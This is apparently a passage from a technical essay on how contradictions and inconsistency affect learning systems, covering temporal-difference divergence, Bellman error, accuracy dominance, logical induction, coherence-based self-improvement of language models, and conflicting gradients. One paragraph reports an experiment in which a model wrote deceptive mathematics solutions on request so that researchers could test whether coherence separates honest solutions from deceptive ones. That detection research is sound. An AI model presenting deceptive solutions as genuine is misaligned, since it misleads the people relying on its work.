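*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a simple case where this goes wrong. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there is never any reward, so both true values are 0. The program has one weight *w* and estimates the values as *w* and 2*w*. Setting *w* to 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

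Suppose the program updates only its estimate for state 1, a version that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) analyse in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. The error is

δ = 0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w.

With a discount of 0.9, the gap between the target and the estimate for state 1 is 0.8*w*, and with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. If *w* starts at 1, the first update raises the estimate for state 1 from 1 to 1.08. But it also raises the estimate for state 2 from 2 to 2.16, which raises the target from 1.8 to 1.944. The gap therefore grows from 0.8 to 0.864. After 100 updates, *w* is about 2,200.

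Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version refits *w* to both states in every round. The best fit is 1.2γ times the old *w*, so the estimates diverge if the discount factor γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9, they grow by 8 percent per round.

Updating state 2 more often solves the problem. Its error is 0.9·2*w* − 2*w*, or −0.2*w*. The rule multiplies this by 2, because the estimate for state 2 changes twice as fast as *w*. This gives −0.4*w*, compared with 0.8*w* from state 1, so *w* shrinks if the program updates state 2 more than twice as often as state 1. A program that learned from the process as it ran would update state 2 that often, because it would pass through state 1 once and then stay in state 2. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that when estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, learning converges if the program samples states as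 often as the process visits them. It can diverge if the sampling ignores those frequencies.

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep neural networks that learned to play 57 Atari games. They ran 336 combinations of settings three times each on every game. Given the rewards and the discount of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. Some estimates exceeded that limit in 61 percent of the runs with standard Q-learning, which builds its target from the action that currently looks best. Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back down and never grew without bound. Networks with unrealistic estimates also tended to play worse.

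Two of the tested remedies weaken the link between the program's estimates and its own targets. One takes the targets from a separate copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally, and the methods that did this were the most stable. The other adds up the real rewards over several steps before it relies on an estimate. With Q-learning, going from one step to ten reduced the share of runs with impossible values from 94 to 21 percent. Neither remedy fully solves the problem, and in the two-state example, a separate copy only slows the divergence.

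Researchers have also developed gradient temporal-difference methods, learning rules that do not diverge on a well-known test case Leemon Baird published in 1995. But Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that they converge very slowly on it.

### Small gaps between inaccurate values

Estimates can be inaccurate even when learning is stable and the gap is small. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which each state's value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error, which is the average temporal-difference error with its sign reversed. If it is zero in every state and the discount is below 1, all the values are correct. This guarantee depends on the rewards in the equation. No such equation ties a language model's answers to the facts, so they can be perfectly consistent and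 still wrong.

The guarantee says little about errors that are small but not zero. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that

Bellman error = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′),

where Δ is the value error, the estimate minus the true value, and the second term is an average over possible next states. Errors in the same direction therefore partly cancel. If every estimate is too high by a constant *c*, the Bellman error is only (1 − γ)*c*. With a discount of 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of 1. Estimates that are too high or too low by 1 at random have the same Bellman error on average, but are a hundred times more accurate.

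Fujimoto and colleagues assume a discount below 1. As the discount approaches 1, adding a constant to every value has less and less effect on the Bellman error, and at 1 it has none. In a game that always ends in a win worth 1, with no other rewards and no discount, every position is worth 1. If a program has records only from the middle of games and values every position at 101, each estimate matches the next and the Bellman error is zero. A single record of the final move would show a gap of 100. Without such a record, adding any number to all the values leaves every comparison unchanged.

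This weak signal also helps explain why temporal-difference learning is slow when the discount is close to 1. Relative temporal-difference learning addresses this by subtracting a baseline from each update. Sakha, Kamalapurkar and Meyn (2026) proved that the method is stable at any discount if its estimates are weighted sums of features and the baseline reflects how often each state and action occurs in the data.

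Missing data can hide an error even when the discount is below 1. Suppose one state leads to another, there are no rewards, and the program has recorded only that step. With a discount of 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second give a Bellman error of zero, although both true values are 0. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the data leave out any step that matters for the prediction, infinitely many wrong sets of values can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining data.

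They then compared two training methods on five simulated robot tasks. One, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts both estimates in each pair to reduce the gap between them. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the later estimate fixed while it adjusts the earlier one, and refreshes the fixed values from time to time. The researchers wanted the values for a skilled controller, but most of the data came from noisier versions of it. In the task with a humanoid robot, the results at the highest noise level were:

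| Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, as a share of the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 10% |

The method with much more internal disagreement was far more accurate, and it also had the lower value error on every other set of noisy data. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that residual minimisation can make two estimates agree by changing the later one to suit the earlier one, without bringing either closer to the truth. When the data came from the skilled controller, both methods were fairly accurate. The Bellman error was then a reasonable guide to progress within one method, but still a poor way to compare methods.

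But inaccurate values do not always lead to bad decisions. If two actions are really worth 10 and 8, a program that values them at 110 and 108 still chooses the better one, while a program with the much closer estimates of 8 and 9 chooses the worse. In some of van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs, the program played reasonably well even with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the actions were still in roughly the right order.

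## What theory guarantees when inconsistency is removed

Making a language model's probabilities consistent can guarantee a gain in accuracy, though usually a small one, even though a language model has no counterpart to the Bellman equation.

### Accuracy dominance

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Anna Berg was born in Oslo" and 0.6 to "Anna Berg was not born in Oslo". If she was born there, the Brier scores are 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52. If she wasn't, the total is the same. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case, so the change improves accuracy even if nobody knows where she was born.

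Every inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent replacement that scores better on accuracy whatever turns out to be true. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance. De Finetti first studied it using the Brier score, and Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) used it to defend consistency without appealing to losing bets. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved the result for every continuous proper scoring rule.

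A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65. Scoring by the absolute gap between probability and outcome is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.47 for stating 0.65. The dominance result also fails for this rule. For a claim and its negation, the total gap if the claim is true and the total gap if it is false always add up to 2, so no pair of probabilities beats another in both cases. Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total penalty is a sum of separate scores, an assumption that *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) weakens.

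The geometric proof represents the two probabilities as a point, with the claim's probability on the horizontal axis and its negation's on the vertical axis. The perfect forecast is the corner (1, 0) if the claim is true and the corner (0, 1) if it is false, and the consistent forecasts lie on the line between them. With more statements, each possible combination of truth values has its own corner, and the consistent forecasts fill the region between the corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that matches the facts.

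Let *f* be a forecast outside the region, *g* the nearest point inside it, and *v* any corner. The lines from *g* to *f* and from *g* to *v* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from *g* towards *v* would lead closer to *f*. It follows that

|*f* − *v*|² ≥ |*g* − *v*|² + |*f* − *g*|².

Moving from *f* to *g* therefore improves the score by at least the squared distance between them, whichever corner is correct. In the example, that distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure that satisfies the same inequality.

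The gain can exceed this minimum. For example, a model might give 0.95 to "Anna Berg was born in Oslo" but only 0.55 to "Anna Berg was born in Norway" (the two numbers are from Predd and colleagues). The nearest consistent forecast gives 0.75 to both. This improves the total by 0.08 if she was born in Oslo or outside Norway, and by 0.48 if she was born elsewhere in Norway.

### Repairs that carry no guarantee

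A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation could also become consistent by moving to 0.9 and 0.1. Its total squared error would then fall from 0.52 to 0.02 if the claim is true, but rise to 1.62 if it is false. Only consistent pairs that give the claim a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to lower the error. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it on average only if such claims are true more than about 69 percent of the time, which can't be determined from the inconsistency alone.

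Predd and colleagues also proved that no forecast dominates a consistent one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. For a claim and its negation, the repair with the largest guaranteed gain lowers or raises both probabilities by the same amount, as long as neither passes 0 or 1, so a model that leaned towards the wrong answer before the repair still does afterwards.

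Removing inconsistency guarantees less for plain beliefs than for probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) scores each true belief as a gain and each false belief as a larger loss, for example +1 and −2. Believing two incompatible statements then scores −1 if one is true and −4 if both are false, while believing neither scores 0. Giving up both beliefs therefore always improves the score, but giving up only one may not, because it could be the true one.

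Even this can fail with more statements. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has inconsistent beliefs, but 99 of them are true, so the score is always 97. Dropping the belief about one ticket restores consistency but lowers the score to 96, unless that ticket wins.

Partly reducing inconsistency can improve or worsen accuracy, depending on how it is done. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that some methods always improve it, such as moving part of the way along the straight line to the nearest consistent forecast. For example, going from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55 lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.505. But 0.9 and 0.15 are also closer to consistency than 0.6 and 0.6, and their total is about 1.53 if the claim is false.

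Accuracy can also improve while consistency gets worse. If a claim is true, changing the probabilities of the claim and its negation from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.4 lowers the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.20, even though the new probabilities sum to 1.2. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that past a certain point, changes in reasoning that raise expected accuracy often raise expected inconsistency too. Babic (2021) points out in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that updating inconsistent probabilities by Bayes' theorem can also make them less consistent, depending on the data.

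### Improvement with limited computing power

Finding the nearest consistent forecast requires knowing which combinations of truth values are possible, and thirty basic statements have more than a billion combinations. Shortcuts work in many cases, but with every known method, even checking whether a list of logical statements can all be true takes an enormous amount of work in the worst case. In arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether it follows from the axioms.

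Consistency also requires certainty about every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating the digit.

The guarantee also holds when a repair enforces only some of the rules, because the geometric argument works for any convex region (one without dents) that contains all the corners. For example, a repair could require only that the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to 1. Moving to the nearest forecast that meets this requirement would still improve the total score. This assumes that one can change the chosen probabilities without changing the others. Retraining a network changes shared weights, so it may also change answers that were not part of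 the repair.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask how probabilities should improve as a reasoner thinks for longer. They treat each probability as a market price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and if the reasoner gives it a probability of 50 percent, anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof arrived, make 50 cents on each new share without further risk.

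A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can exploit them. This criterion relaxes de Finetti's test, which rules out every sure loss, including those that only unlimited computation could find. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of trading strategies, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing.

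The resulting probabilities are fully consistent only in the limit of endless computation, but they begin to satisfy logical relations much earlier. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. As the algorithm assigns probabilities for more inputs, its probabilities for the three outputs come to add up to about 1, long before anyone could finish running the program on those inputs. This happens even though the algorithm hasn't yet determined which output is right, because traders would profit if the sum kept differing from 1.

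Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". They proved that no computable formula can give, for every provable statement, the time by which its probability will be close to 1, because such a formula could also be used to decide which statements are provable.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can become more accurate without new observations of the world. But it relies on proofs to settle which prices were wrong, and proofs can do this only for questions that reasoning can answer. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast such questions with the result of an unseen coin toss, which reasoning can't reveal. Reasoning can't reveal Anna Berg's birthplace either, unless it follows from other things the model has learned correctly.

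### Joint probability as a guide to correct answers

Language models sometimes become more accurate when they work only with their own answers, for example when two copies of a model debate a question. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain this through coherence, which is how well a model can predict each of its answers from the others. For a list of answers *a*₁ to *aₙ*, they define it as

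χ = log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ P(*aₙ* | *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁),

where each P is the probability the model gives to an answer after seeing the earlier questions and answers. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole list.

Their example has two questions, about the sauce for a burger and the sauce for fries. The model assigns a probability of 30 percent to mayonnaise for both. It assigns 17.5 percent to each of four other pairs, which combine mustard or some other sauce on the burger with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. For each question alone, mayonnaise is the least likely answer, at 30 percent against 35 percent for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most likely pair and therefore the most coherent.

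A list with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to write down in the best possible code. That is 1.74 bits for the mayonnaise pair and 2.51 for each of the others. The most coherent list therefore has the shortest description. Learning theorists have long used a preference for short descriptions as regularization, a penalty that keeps a program from fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

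This connection leads to a bound on accuracy. Suppose *N* randomly chosen questions come with correct answers, and one picks the list that does best on them after subtracting a penalty for its description length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*),

where *G* is twice the description length of the fully correct list, plus about 1.44. The guarantee is strong only if the model already finds the correct answers, taken together, very probable.

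The guaranteed accuracy falls quickly as the model gives the correct answers less probability. With 1,000 questions, 1,000 labelled examples drawn from them with repetition, and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 74 percent if the model gives each correct answer a probability of 99 percent after seeing the earlier correct ones. At 90 percent it falls to 21 percent, and at 50 percent the formula guarantees nothing. A model that gave every correct answer 90 percent could get them all right by choosing the most probable answer each time, so the bound is far too loose to explain the improvements researchers have observed.

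Qiu and colleagues also asked which model should supply the probabilities. They proved that a related lower bound on accuracy is highest for the model closest to the true source of the data, and they recommend a pretrained model as the best available approximation. The proof applies when δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) far exceeds the description length of the answers. If the answers take 1,000 bits to describe, a δ that small means the bound guarantees nothing without many thousands of labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues stress that a method with the best worst-case bound may perform worse than others in typical cases, and they did not compare their method with other kinds of regularization.

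The condition on the data source matters more. In the theorem, this source produces the correct answers, but a pretrained model approximates the source of its training text, which includes popular misconceptions. Several misconceptions of the same kind may predict one another well. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, but they accept that the method may settle on coherent, false answers if the true answers are not more coherent than an average list of answers drawn from the model.

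Self-revision uses no labelled examples, so these bounds don't apply to it. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone has the same effect as the regularized training if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They argue for this heuristically, assuming that the pretrained model already contains the information that the labels would provide.

The definition of coherence also assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference. Suppose a model gives its answer to the first question a probability of 60 percent and its answer to the second, given the first, 50 percent, for a joint probability of 0.30. In the opposite order, the figures might be 80 and 50 percent, for a joint probability of 0.40. Coherence, the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability, would then be −1.74 in one order and −1.32 in the other. An exact Bayesian reasoner would get the same joint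 probability in either order. For language models the assumption is an approximation, because they read examples in sequence and their training depends on the order of the data. Qiu and colleagues have no bound on its error. The assumption may hold better for larger models, which tend to follow Bayes' theorem more closely.

Qiu and colleagues answer that their algorithm, Gibbs sampling, doesn't need the assumption to hold exactly. It repeatedly removes one answer and draws a new one from the model's probabilities given all the others. (Internal coherence maximization, a related method, also predicts each answer from all the others.) The sampling steps make sense without the assumption, but the proof that they lead to coherent lists relies on it.

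In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. When a model with 0.6 billion weights scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions in a group helped the model predict each other more than the deceptive ones did. This supports a link between coherence and truth, at least for lies that a model writes on request.

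Another experiment ran a version of the algorithm with a small Llama model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30 to 40 percent on 200 new problems. But individual runs peaked around round 20, at an average of 46 percent, so much of the gain was lost by the end. Stopping at the peak would require a way to check the answers, as it does when a Hopfield network unlearns.

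Qiu and colleagues also ran 2,048 rounds on twelve science questions and four emotional ones, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They chose the setup that showed this effect most clearly, and they measured style, not correctness.

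## Training examples that pull the weights in opposite directions

Conflict can affect a network during training, because different examples can push the same weights in different directions. The network described earlier, whose output equals its single weight *w*, stalled halfway between two targets for the same input. With targets of 1 and −1, it stalls at *w* = 0, where the squared error on each example is 1.

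Whether the weight stays there depends on the size of the training steps. The average loss is *w*² + 1, and its slope is 2*w*. Each step subtracts the slope times the learning rate, η, which multiplies *w* by 1 − 2η. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* shrinks by a fifth at every step and approaches zero. With a learning rate of 1.05, the factor is −1.1, so each step moves *w* to the other side of zero and 10% further from it. Starting from 0.1, *w* moves to −0.11 and then to 0.121. The first example's loss goes from 0.81 to 1.23 and back down to 0.77, while the second's goes from 1.21 to 0.79 and up to 1.26. The average rises only from 1.01 to 1.015 over these two steps, so the swings are hard to detect from the average alone.

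To avoid this, the learning rate (η) must stay below 2 divided by the curvature. The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and it is 2 in this example. In a network with many weights, the limit depends on the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, called the sharpness. The sharpness usually rises during training, which is known as progressive sharpening. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* that it often stays close to 2/η, the limit above which the weights would be expected to diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the weights oscillate without diverging. The oscillation limits the sharpness by slowly pushing the weights towards flatter regions.

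The reason sharpness rises is less clear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticizes influential earlier studies for assuming progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism. One possible mechanism is a large-scale version of the conflict between the two examples.

### Outliers with opposing signals

For *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used all the images at every step and recorded each image's loss. They picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye.

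The images formed pairs of groups. One group showed planes against a bright blue sky, and its partner showed other things against the same sky. A step that strengthened the link between blue and "plane" lowered the loss on the first group and raised it on the second, and the next step did the reverse. Cars and trucks formed another pair, because both have wheels and headlights. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw the same pattern in several other kinds of network, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In its training text, one group of passages had a new line after a colon and the opposing group had the word "the". Sorting by eye leaves room for judgement, and Rosenfeld and Risteski offer no formal definition of a group, but they published samples of the unsorted images.

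In their explanation of the oscillation, a network early in training can't yet distinguish a bird from a plane, but it can detect blue. So when it detects blue, it predicts "plane" about as often as sky pictures show planes, and the pulls from the two groups balance. As the network learns subtler features, it amplifies the signals that pass through its layers, including blue. A small change in how it uses blue then has a much larger effect on its output.

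The one-weight network shows this if a second layer multiplies its output by *c*. The average loss becomes *c*²*w*² + 1, with a curvature in *w* of 2*c*². When *c* is 1, the learning rate limit is 1, so a rate of 0.5 is safe. If training raises *c* to 2, the curvature rises from 2 to 8, the limit falls to 0.25, and *w* starts to oscillate. Rosenfeld and Risteski proved a similar result for a simple two-layer network with a rare but large opposing feature. The sharpness falls as the network stops using that feature, then rises as the network amplifies the useful ones. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, which rule out oscillation, so they showed the oscillation in simulations.

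Experiments support part of this account. When Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the partly trained classifier a plain block of sky blue, the probability it assigned to "plane" rose and fell from step to step, as they had predicted. Its internal response to the colour grew quickly and then slowly declined. When they trained another network with a learning rate small enough to eliminate the oscillation, its response to such features kept growing. This suggests that oscillation helps reduce a network's reliance on crude cues.

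But that experiment examines only the effects of oscillation. The main evidence that opposing groups cause the edge of stability is that the swings in their losses grow before the overall loss spikes. Rosenfeld and Risteski call this causal link a conjecture. A more direct test would remove one group of each pair and check whether the sharpness still rose to its limit. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that opposing signals are necessary. It produces sharpening, self-stabilisation and regular loss spikes in a model with one small feature to learn and one large, irrelevant feature.

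Kwag and colleagues tested the causal effect of instability on learning. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split the run in two when it reached the edge of stability. One copy kept its learning rate, while the other continued at half that rate, which doubled the sharpness at which training becomes unstable and so moved it away from the edge. The researchers tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, borderline images, images they had altered to look extreme, and typical images they had deliberately mislabeled.

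Staying at the edge sped up learning on the extreme and the mislabelled images, and slowed it on the other two groups. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it sped up learning only on the mislabelled images. A typical photograph of a truck labelled "car" contradicts the correctly labelled trucks, so in this experiment instability helped the network memorise contradictory examples. The effect also appeared in other types of network, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

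### Zero-sum learning in language models

Rosenfeld and Risteski's most extreme groups make up a small part of the data. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that ordinary examples also oppose one another, and that this slows the training of language models as a whole. They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million weights on web text. In each, the loss fell quickly for about 5,000 steps and then much more slowly, a change they call loss deceleration. According to their fitted curves, each doubling of the training steps cut the smallest model's loss by about 11 percent before the slowdown and by 0.9 percent after it.

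Progress could slow down because the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) changes less, or because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues define destructive interference as

D = 1 − |Σᵢ Δℓᵢ| / Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ|,

where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token *i* between two points in training. If one token improves by 3 and another gets worse by 2, the net gain is 1 out of a total movement of 5, and D is 0.8. A value of 1 means complete cancellation, which Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning. The change in the average loss equals the average movement per token times (1 − D).

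Around the time of the slowdown, the average movement fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes progress ten times slower, so cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown. The gradients of individual tokens also became almost completely opposed, and further analysis traced most of the cancellation in the losses to this opposition.

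High destructive interference may be a sign that a model is approaching the best compromise available to a network of its size, rather than a sign of a problem. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients add up to zero, so their destructive interference is exactly 1 unless the network fits every example perfectly. The two examples with targets 1 and −1 reach that value at *w* = 0, which is the best the network can do.

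The effect of model size fits this interpretation. After the slowdown, doubling the number of training steps cut the loss of the 472-million-weight model by 2.4 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the smallest model. The larger models had less cancellation between tokens at this stage, even though their gradients were more opposed when averaged over all the weights. Mircea and colleagues explain that a larger model still has more weights on which the tokens agree, so it has more ways to improve on many tokens at once. Two models from another project, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, showed the same slowdown, but they had too few saved copies to measure their interference.

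Mircea and colleagues also considered whether progressive sharpening caused the cancellation by making steps overshoot for some tokens. They found that sharpness peaked and began to fall before the slowdown. But they measured sharpness along the direction of each training step, which may not be the sharpest direction, so the result doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and Risteski. It does suggest that opposed gradients can slow training without making it unstable.

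The slow phase is still useful. Copies of the 1-billion-weight model saved after its slowdown typically did better on practical tasks than copies of the 7-billion-weight model that had the same loss but were saved before its slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size, but it gives us a reason not to treat zero-sum learning as only a fault.

### Gradient surgery and its critics

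If opposition holds training back, removing it should help. Researchers have tried this mostly in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, compare the tasks' gradients in pairs. If two gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ point apart (*g*₁·*g*₂ < 0), their method, PCGrad, replaces the first with

*g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂,

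and does the same to the second, using the original *g*₁. This removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For example, let *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers the second loss but leaves the first unchanged. Surgery turns the gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A small step against their sum, (0.5, 1.5), lowers both losses.

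Surgery can also prevent a useful compromise. In the one-weight example, the gradients are exactly opposed for any *w* between −1 and 1, and the projection reduces both to zero. If training starts at *w* = 0.9, it stays there with an average loss of 1.81, while ordinary training would lower the loss to 1. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped losses and small enough steps, their method reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the second outcome to be rare, because gradients computed on random batches are unlikely to be exactly opposed.

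"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" attributes the harm to a combination it calls the "tragic triad": opposed gradients, a large difference in their sizes, and high curvature. It doesn't treat opposition alone as harmful, since the average gradient still points the right way. When all three conditions occur together, the larger gradient dominates, and the update helps its task less and harms the other more than the gradients predict. A network trained with gradient surgery learned about 70 percent of 50 simulated robot tasks, while standard networks learned fewer than half.

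Two studies from 2022 challenged such results. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several related methods with the simplest alternative, training on the sum of the losses. None of them consistently beat this simple method when it used the usual techniques against overfitting and, on the robot tasks, better reward scaling. On a task with 40 facial attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and it took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

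Kurin and colleagues suspect that the special methods help mainly by preventing overfitting. One of these methods, GradDrop, randomly discards parts of the gradients to reduce clashes between positive and negative values. A version that ignored the signs did nearly as well, so GradDrop probably didn't work by removing conflict. They consider the overfitting explanation only partial, and they allow that the plain sum may do worse in some settings.

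Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, gave the tasks different fixed weights instead. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, with French making up between 10 and 90 percent of the examples. The results traced a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages, and PCGrad and the other special methods only reached points along it. With French and Romanian, which had much less data, a fixed ratio of about 30 to 70 did better on new text than any special method.

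Xin and colleagues attribute many of the reported gains to poor tuning of the simple method. The choice of which few learning rates to try affected the results six to seven times as much as the random starting point did. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut the training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. When they spent the same computing time on a larger network instead, results improved for both languages.

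In *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove all conflicts between tasks and argue that this makes it easier to choose between trade-offs. In *GCond*, Limarenko, Studenikina and colleagues (2025) combine PCGrad with gradients accumulated over several batches, which they present as an efficient solution for large networks. *AutoScale* (2025) returns to the weighted sum and uses measures such as the angle between gradients only to choose the sum's weights. Given Xin and colleagues' findings, a method's gains over a weighted sum are convincing only if the sum's weights and learning rate were tuned as carefully as the method was.

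Gradient surgery may have little conflict to remove in large language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on six languages and one with 750 million on six kinds of English text. They measured the cosine between the gradients of different sources, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine rarely fell below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad therefore performed about as well as mixing the data.

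This is compatible with the nearly complete opposition that Mircea and colleagues measured, because they compared single tokens. Suppose that in each of two languages, one token pulls a weight by +5 and another by −4. The destructive interference among the four pulls is 0.89, but the average pull is +0.5 in both languages, so the languages agree perfectly. The amount of conflict researchers find therefore depends on how they group the examples.

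Conflict may be more common in specialised systems. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that 53.8 percent of the interactions between writing a report and meeting clinical constraints were negative. Two unrelated gradients would also interact negatively about half the time, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of systematic conflict.

### Opposed gradients and contradictory claims

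These studies support a link between opposed gradients and one kind of instability, the oscillation of weights and losses during training. This oscillation can't explain why a finished model answers the same question differently from one moment to the next, because its weights no longer change. The experiments also don't cover dissonant updates, which train a model on a fact that contradicts one it has already learned and can do damage too.

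Training examples can also pull in opposite directions without contradicting each other. Suppose that of ten similar passages ending in a colon, six continue with a new line and four with "the". The best prediction for a new line is then 60 percent. Under the usual loss for language models, each passage pulls on the model's score for a new line with a strength equal to the gap between prediction and outcome. At 60 percent, six passages pull the score up by 0.4 each and four pull it down by 0.6 each, so the pulls total 2.4 in each direction and cancel. All ten passages are correct English, and the model could do better only by using something else in the text, such as a phrase that announces a list. Similarly, the one-weight network could fit conflicting targets once it had an input that identified the source.

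The arithmetic would be the same if six of ten biographies gave Anna Berg's birthplace as Oslo and four gave it as Turin, although at least four of them would be wrong. A program that used opposed gradients to detect contradictions would flag the colons as well as the birthplaces.

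## Models trained from scratch on contradictory texts

A model trained on conflicting biographies of Anna Berg should favour the more common birthplace, whether or not it is right. Correct claims can also be more consistent than incorrect ones, because a correct method gives the same answer every time, while careless mistakes vary. If this consistency alone makes a model favour the correct answer, ordinary training already resolves some contradictions correctly. Testing this requires texts in which right and wrong answers are equally common and look alike.

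For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) wrote a program to generate contradictory texts, then trained language models on them from scratch. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which is 2*x* + 15. In one version of the corpus the errors are random, so the wrong solution might end in 2*x* + 11. In another version, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type use the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which always turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5.

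### Measuring a preference for the correct answer

The usual measure is pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Suppose a problem has 12 possible random errors, the average in Krestnikov's corpus. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which error will appear, gives 50 percent to the correct solution and about 4 percent to each error. Its pair accuracy on such problems is 100 percent, although it gives the correct solution no more probability than the wrong ones combined.

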